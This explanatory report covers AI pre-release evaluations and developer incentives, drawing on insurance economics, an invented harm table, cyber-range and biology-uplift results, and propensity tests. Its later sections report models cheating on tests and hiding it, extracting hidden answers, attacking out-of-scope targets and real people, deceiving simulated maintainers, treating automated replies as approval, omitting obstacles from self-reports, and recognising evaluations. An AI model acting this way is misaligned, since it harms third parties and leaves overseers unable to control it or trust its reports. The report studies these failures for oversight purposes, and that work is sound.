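# Testing AI models before release and giving developers reasons for care afterwards

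## What a model is and what its developer does: two hidden sources of risk

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data rather than from a programmer's step-by-step instructions. Developers of the most capable models usually test them before offering them to outside users. These pre-deployment evaluations cover a model's capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict harmful use. After release, the developer still makes choices that affect other people, such as how closely to watch for misuse, how fast to repair faults and how much to spend on security. Governments, courts, customers and insurers can influence those choices by monitoring the developer, making it pay for harm or rewarding it for care.

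Testing and incentives address different sources of harm. Some harm depends on the model's capability, which is what it can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it to perform as well as possible, and on its propensity, which is what it tends to do when several actions are available. Harm also depends on the developer's effort, or care, which includes anything the developer spends money or time on to lower expected harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even when a conscientious firm runs it, and a much weaker model can still do damage if its developer doesn't read reports of fraud. People outside the firm can't see the full range of the model's behavior or how much care the firm takes. Economists have studied problems of this kind for half a century, often in the context of insurance.

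### Two terms from insurance

A hidden type is a fact about a model or a developer that is fixed before the decision to release and that others cannot see. Life insurers face a similar problem. Some applicants are more likely than others to die young, and at least some of them know it, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. If the insurer charges everybody the same premium, high-risk people buy more cover and low-risk people buy less, so claims are higher than the population's average risk would suggest. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs outside insurance. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2001) on that year's economics prize, George Akerlof showed how a market can shrink to its low-quality goods when sellers know more about quality than buyers do.

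Buyers of AI products face a mild version of this problem. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming* (2025) suggests that customers who cannot judge a new AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) may adopt it more slowly and pay less for it. Benchmark scores help only partly, because they are poor predictors of performance in real work. The problem is harder for safety than for quality, because much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who never bought it, so their wariness does not lower its price.

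A hidden action is a choice that affects others but that they cannot directly observe. Homeowners with full fire insurance have less reason to check the stove before going out, and the insurer cannot see whether they do. Economists call this moral hazard. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, traces the name to fire insurance, which makes people less careful and, in extreme cases, makes arson profitable. He preferred the plainer terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" because he thought the insurance terms fitted only special cases.

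In Arrow's general set-up, an agent chooses an action that affects a principal's welfare, and the principal fixes the agent's reward in advance as a function of what the principal will be able to observe. Chance must also affect the outcome, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from it. Whether a house burns down, for example, depends on luck as well as on the owner's care. The two need not have a contract. Arrow counts a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver injures as the principal, though he admits that this is an odd use of language. He also treats society as the principal of a polluter whose conduct it cannot fully monitor. An AI developer stands in much the same relation to the public as the polluter does.

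The lecture overheads *Moral Hazard* (1999) also distinguish the two problems by their timing. In adverse selection, Smith's type is set before he and Jones agree on a contract, and Jones does not see it. In moral hazard, the two start with the same information, and Smith takes his unseen action after they have agreed. For AI models, the dividing point is the decision to release. A model's type already exists on the day of the test, so a good enough test could find it, but the developer's effort over the following year has not happened yet. A test can measure the safeguards that the developer has already built, but nobody can test in January whether the firm will still be answering incident reports in October. Others can only watch the effort as it happens or give the developer reasons to make it.

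Some AI research uses the same vocabulary but treats the AI system itself as the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies "moral hazard" to a system whose internal operations people cannot observe, and "adverse selection" to the opacity of a model before anyone gives it a task. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) has language models play a game in which each can pay to uncover a hazard that threatens another. This use of the terms is reasonable, but when the question is how to govern developers, the developer is the agent. The model's dispositions, including any disposition to deceive the people testing it, are then part of the model's type.

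### Who is in the dark

Unlike an applicant for life insurance, who knows something the insurer does not, a developer may not know its own model's type. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call this the unexpected capabilities problem and give several reasons for it. Particular skills can improve suddenly as models grow, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. A general-purpose model might do well at more tasks than anyone can test. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers markedly. Users can also discover faults late. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction.

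Developers have had to make release decisions in this state. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies had not established whether their models were dangerous or safe, whereas an applicant who hides a heart condition knows about it.

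Outsiders know even less than the developer. They do not see the model's type, what the developer has learned about it, or how much effort the developer makes. Bengio and colleagues write that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how firms develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced models. Part of the reason is legitimate, since firms have trade secrets to protect. But developers also have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive is at work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the core challenge of AI regulation as "information asymmetry under uncertainty", which fits here because developers know more than outsiders but neither group knows enough.

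The right policy depends partly on whether the developer knows that its model is dangerous. If it knows, the difficulty is getting it to disclose what it knows. If it doesn't know, a duty to disclose yields nothing, and somebody has to find out. The two cases are connected because what a developer knows depends on how hard it chooses to look, so the search for a hidden type is itself a hidden action. Thorough testing costs money and may reveal problems that delay a release, which gives a firm under pressure some reason to stay ignorant.

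Economic theory has models in which both problems occur together. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020), the agent belongs to one of several types and picks one of several actions, each with its own cost, while the principal observes only the outcome. The paper uses the example of health insurance, where customers may or may not have a pre-existing condition and may or may not exercise and go for check-ups. An insurer that receives a large claim cannot tell whether it resulted from a pre-existing condition or from neglect. Similarly, someone who learns of an AI incident from the news cannot tell whether a careful firm failed to catch a dangerous model or a careless firm mishandled an ordinary one.

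### From training to incidents

Both problems can arise at more than one point in a model's life. Bengio and colleagues divide that life into stages, from data collection through training, building a usable system and deployment to monitoring and updates. They add that the stages overlap and that different firms sometimes carry them out.

The model's type takes shape in training, and so does some of the developer's effort. The developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or spend more on teaching the model to decline harmful requests, and outsiders see little of this work. This complicates the textbook order, in which the type comes first and hidden effort follows. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) studies an agent who starts with a private type and then chooses a hidden action, and contrasts this with a model by Krähmer in which the agent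 first invests in its own type. A developer does both, first putting unseen care into making the model and then, once the model's type is fixed, deciding how much unseen care to take in running it.

Internal use often comes next, before any outside customer has access. Staff and paid testers work with the model, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that this blurs the line between development and deployment. Thieves can also steal the model at this stage. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies deploy internally. A dangerous model and lax security can therefore do harm together before release, and a test scheduled just before release comes too late to prevent it.

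Evaluation aims to reveal a model's hidden type, but it involves a hidden action, elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capability in the test. A poor score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester put little effort into elicitation. After evaluation, the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for validating that decision before release.

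How the developer releases a model determines how much its effort after release can reduce the risk. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can download and run it. Nobody can then recall the model, users can remove safeguards more easily, and much of the use happens where the developer cannot monitor it. Most of the later effort is no longer possible, so the risk depends almost entirely on the model's type. Release may also involve a deployer, a firm that builds the model into a product or service such as a customer-service chatbot. If the deployer is separate from the developer, its care is another hidden action, which the developer may see no better than the public does.

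Updates can make a model's test results out of date. Further training can extend its skills, and new tools can let it do more with the skills it already has. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and again before any large update.

When an incident occurs, its severity usually depends on the developer's effort: whether anyone notices, how quickly the developer repairs the fault, and whether it warns others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the concern that some kinds of incident may persist even though established technical practices could avoid them. Better tests of the model would do little about that, because the remedy is already known but nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Incidents also provide some information about the model's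 type, since they can reveal a capability that no test had found.

### An invented example

The chance that a released model causes serious harm in a given year, p(type, effort), depends on the model's type and its developer's effort. The expected harm is this chance multiplied by the size of the harm. Tests are meant to keep models of a bad type from being released, and incentives are meant to raise developers' effort on the models that are released.

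The following numbers are invented and describe no real model or firm. One model in five is dangerous and the other four are safe, in the sense of less dangerous. Harm, if it happens, costs $1bn. The developer chooses between low effort and high effort, and high effort costs it $5m. Two levels are a common simplification; *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) gives an AI company the same choice between high and low effort, out of its insurer's sight. The yearly chances of harm are these:

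| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous model | 20% | 2% |

With no test and low effort, the four models in five that are safe contribute 0.8 × 1% × $1bn, or $8m, to the expected harm per model developed. The dangerous fifth contributes 0.2 × 20% × $1bn, or $40m, which brings the total to $48m. A perfect test would block every dangerous model and let every safe one through, and we assume that a blocked model does no harm. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

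| Remedies in place | From safe models | From dangerous models | Expected yearly harm per model developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, low effort | $8m | $40m | $48m |
| No test, high effort | $0.8m | $4m | $4.8m |
| Perfect test, low effort | $8m | $0 | $8m |
| Perfect test, high effort | $0.8m | $0 | $0.8m |

Each remedy leaves in place the risk that the other addresses. After a perfect test, $8m of expected harm remains, all of it from careless handling of models that passed. With high effort and no test, $4.8m remains, of which $4m comes from dangerous models that developers handle carefully. Expected harm falls below $1m only when the two remedies are combined.

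Effort alone does better here than the perfect test alone, but different numbers could reverse that ranking. If determined users could get past the safeguards, high effort might only halve the risk from a dangerous model, to 10%. Expected harm with high effort and no test would then be $20.8m, and the test alone would do better. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether care still works when the model is dangerous. The table also overstates the value of testing, because it leaves out the harm that a blocked model might do inside the firm and the benefits that users lose when a model isn't released.

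The table leaves out the $5m cost of high effort. For society, high effort is worth this cost even with a safe model, because it cuts the expected yearly harm from $10m to $1m. Whether it is worth the cost to the developer depends on the developer's liability share, the fraction of expected harm that it expects to pay for.

The example also shows how little an outsider learns from a model's record. A careless developer with a safe model causes harm in 1% of years, while a careful developer with a dangerous model causes it in 2%, so ranking the two developers' diligence by their accidents would, over enough years, put them in the wrong order. A single year without harm is also weak evidence that a model is safe. An observer who knows that effort is low should lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%.

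Early proposals for rules on frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, already asked for both remedies. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, have outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. Afterwards developers were to monitor the model, reassess it as new information came in, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw it at short notice. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 98% agreed that the leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, and 98% that they should closely monitor their systems afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers would do enough of this voluntarily, and they discussed penalties and government licences as ways to compel them.

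## What tests before release can show about hidden capabilities

No real test is as good as the perfect one in the invented example. Capability evaluations can establish fairly firmly that a model has a dangerous ability, but they give much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Following an evaluation from start to finish helps explain why.

### From threat model to decision

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how the AI model would help. In one threat model, a novice makes a virus in a laboratory with a chatbot's advice. In another, an AI model breaks into a company's network without human direction. For the novice, testers need to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than without it. For the network attack, they need to know what the model can do alone.

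Testers then need tasks that stand in for the harm, since they can't cause the harm itself. Cybersecurity testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In chemistry and biology, many of the tasks are exam questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre for AI standards. Roughly 30 leading models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill. Laboratory tasks need harmless substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026,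 had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

The third step is elicitation. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards, write its instructions and run it in a harness, or scaffold, the software that gives the model its task and tools and controls what it remembers. They also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Realistic conditions bring out more of a model's ability, but they can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), some of the agents then went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened internet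 access before resuming most of its testing.

Testers then score the attempts, which includes deciding whether the model solved each task or cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI checked five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all of them cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Someone also has to decide how high a score is too high. OpenAI grades its models under its own Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are High and Critical. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that a 2026 executive order has US national security agencies set a classified threshold for cyber capability. Any threshold needs a separate argument that links scores to harm. Answering two thirds of DualChem's questions correctly does not by itself show whether a model would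 help anyone make a weapon. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the model may also have run out of tokens, had a poor harness or been unlucky. It may even have underperformed on purpose, which is a problem of hidden values.

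A model's success rate depends on its tools, its token budget and the skill of whoever writes the prompts. Someone who wants to misuse the model can look for the conditions that work best, so the relevant quantity is the highest success rate under any conditions that misusers can reach. Testers measure the success rate under a few conditions. Apart from sampling error, their best result is a lower bound on that maximum, and further tests under weak conditions cannot turn it into an upper bound.

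AISI's 2026 cyber tests provide several examples. The institute builds ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network that can be taken over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

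Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range. A developer that took this April failure as proof that the model couldn't carry out such attacks would have been wrong within weeks. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

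In December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. The Last Ones has a route to takeover that its designers planted, while Zero Energy has none and has stronger defences. The outcomes on all three ranges were these:

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 |
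| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (December) | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still arise by chance more than a third of the time, so Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 26%. Even a modest rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because at 30% per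 independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%.

What a success shows also depends on the test's conditions. AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Zero Energy removed some of those conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with three separate network zones and automated protection on its machines. The models started without any login and had to obtain an administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

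But the range had no security staff to notice an intrusion, and the testers had switched off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons. A router fault also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, as cautioning against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". Most of these caveats limit how far the finding extends to real companies, but it is still serious because the models found attack routes that nobody had planted.

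Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that experts spent five months building and securing the range, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain a challenge for much longer. Two models now solve it every time, so it can't show which of them is better or how much more either could do.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

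Uplift is harder to measure than unaided ability, because testers need human participants as well as models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

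The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models gave no detectable uplift on this measure.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggested some benefit from access to models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the team pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, it estimated that access to models multiplied the chance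 of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore counts against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

Elicitation was part of the problem here too, and this time novices were doing it. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents to the participants, who had trouble getting accurate answers for that task. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If the threat model is an untrained person, the measurement should include clumsy prompting. A determined person with months to practise, or with software that does the prompting, is a different threat, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

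Models have also improved a good deal since the trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's newer general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that in laboratory tests some of the designs showed signs of attaching to all five of their intended targets. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks but without a distinct step up from earlier models. Neither result shows how many of 77 novices would finish the three core tasks with a model from late 2026. The trial is a reason not to guess from benchmarks, since the models of 2025 already outperformed experts on several of them but helped novices only a little.

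### The same model, very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. It gives an unusually clean measurement of how much a harness matters, though it does not test dangerous skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

Under the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories so that earlier work isn't lost. These features affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, well above its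 best result under the Standard harness at any setting. ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. The higher figure is more relevant to misuse, since a misuser has no reason to use the more limited harness.

Comparing models' scores without accounting for the harness causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, spread widely even though the two models were tested with different harnesses.

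OpenAI had already found the effect in that older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's low scores puzzled the company's staff, who examined the game records and saw that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a disappointing score, but a developer has no such reason to look for settings that would raise a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.

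Scoring rules can change a result just as much. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon under three ways of treating such attempts:

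| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of treating the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI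 capabilities.

These differences matter more after release, when the developer no longer chooses all the conditions. Astra was the same model in both ARC Prize tests. If a better way of managing memory had appeared three months after release, users would have gained the extra ability without any new training. Larger token budgets have a similar effect. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit and expected further gains with more tokens. In the earlier notation, the function s(m, ·) may stay fixed after release, but the set of conditions e that people can reach keeps growing, so the maximum of s over that set can rise.

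One remedy is a safety margin, because if better settings can triple a score, a model that scores half the danger threshold could exceed it. Another is to repeat the test whenever important new tools appear, though a developer that has already published the model's weights can do little about the result. That limitation could soon matter in cybersecurity, since Fakti reports AISI's view that abilities comparable to Astra's may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

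### Rare failures and very large numbers of users

Even a test whose conditions match real use exactly has a limit that comes from its size. Suppose that testers want to know how often a model gives a forbidden answer. They run 10,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

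(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

By the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, testers would see at least one failure in more than 95% of test runs of 10,000 trials each.

If people use the model 100 million times, an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses allows up to 30,000 failures. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses. How much this matters depends on the harm each failure does, since a company can tolerate 30,000 rude replies but perhaps not one usable recipe for a pathogen.

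The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few prompts and reword them many times. If they write 100 prompts and reword each one 100 times, and all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 10,000 trials give only as much information as 100 independent trials. The upper bound then rises to about 3%, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the mix of requests the testers drew from, and users may send a different mix. If 1% of real uses come from people trying to get round the safeguards, and one in ten of those attempts succeeds, there will be 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. That is more than three times the upper bound, yet testers who tried only ordinary requests could have seen no failures at all. More trials of the same sort would tighten the bound without correcting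 the error. People who attack a model also learn from one another, so a method that nobody knew on the day of the test can be in common use a week later. Testers should attack the model on purpose to find weaknesses that ordinary requests would miss. However, this does not give a reliable failure rate for the public, because nobody knows in advance how many users will try the same attacks or how skilled they will be.

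### What happens after a positive result

When a test reveals a dangerous capability, developers often release the model with stronger safeguards instead of keeping it off the market, as in the invented example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in July 2026 the company treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and released it with safeguards fitted to each model.

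Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that OpenAI released it to paying users anyway, with tighter restrictions on risky requests. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It also found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions block some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cyber work. Access can also widen quickly. Only two weeks before this release, OpenAI had limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes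 AI Costs*.

Once a developer chooses this route, testers have to examine the safeguards as well as the capability. SecureBio received access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different layers of protection about three weeks before its release. One early version lacked the separate filters that check requests and answers, and the model itself rarely refused to help with evading screening, although earlier models had tended to refuse. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second layer of protection. Tests before release are good for catching this kind of fault because the developer can fix it before the public uses the model.

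Other weaknesses appear, or reappear, only as a model changes. Citing the system card, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart were easier to manipulate into breaking their rules than GPT-6 Astra, and that the company adjusted the models' refusals. Safeguards need this kind of attention for as long as the model is available. Someone has to look for new methods of attack, update the filters, decide who gets fuller access, and stop thieves from copying the weights and running the model without safeguards.

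If a test reveals a dangerous capability and the developer releases the model under safeguards, the model is still dangerous, and the public now relies on the developer's effort to limit the risk. In the invented example, the expected harm from such a model is $20m a year while the developer keeps up its effort and $200m a year if it stops.

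## What tests before release can show about hidden values

Filters on requests and answers mainly protect against users who ask a model for something harmful. A model that works as an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and how likely that is depends on its propensities. A propensity test gives the model several ways to act, some of them dishonest or off limits, to see which it chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it is honest with users when its search tool is broken, and how it behaves in realistic office work. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also examined the model from outside the company.

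Propensity is harder to test than capability. A weak model can't fake a high score, but a model with bad dispositions may be able to behave well during a test as easily as a model with good ones, and it may have reasons to. Capability results also carry over to use more reliably. A model that can find a software flaw in a test can very probably find one elsewhere, but a model that obeys instructions in a test might ignore them in a situation that looks different. Bad conduct in a test is usually more informative than good conduct, though it also needs interpreting.

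### Bad conduct that tests have caught

In September 2026, AISI published a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a cyber task with a limited set of permitted targets, in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the attacked software was out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks included deceiving the simulated developers who maintained the software.

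AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, so vague instructions can't fully explain them. The model often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester could count asking for permission as a good sign, but treating that reply as approval as a bad one.

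AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so 29.2% is not a forecast for the public product. The institute thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier cyber test, in which AISI's agents acted against real people on the live internet. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Most of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

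OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The company built the test after agents in one of its internal cyber evaluations broke out in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It measures whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

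One possible reason for the disagreement is that OpenAI's training fixed the particular failures that its tests look for. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues this from the company's own figures. In a honeypot test, which plants a tempting opportunity to misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work environments, the improvement was only two to three times, according to the critique. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. Minor flags were almost equally common for the two models, according to the critique.

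According to the critique, this pattern is hard to explain in any other way, but that seems too strong. Realistic work includes many borderline cases, and a reviewer will flag some of them whatever the model's dispositions, so the rate would probably not reach zero. Halving the serious flags is also a real improvement. But an outsider learns less from a fall to zero on a test modelled on a recent scandal than from a halving across thousands of ordinary tasks.

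A propensity test has also kept a model off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters (September 2026) reports in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. The model's abilities alone would probably not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already released one model at its Critical level for cybersecurity and would soon release another.

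The system card for that next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared on 17 November. Citing the card, thezvi reports that the model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to interpret.

### When a model recognises the test

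Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Such figures may be too low, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked, though in more realistic tests it rarely says that it thinks it is being tested.

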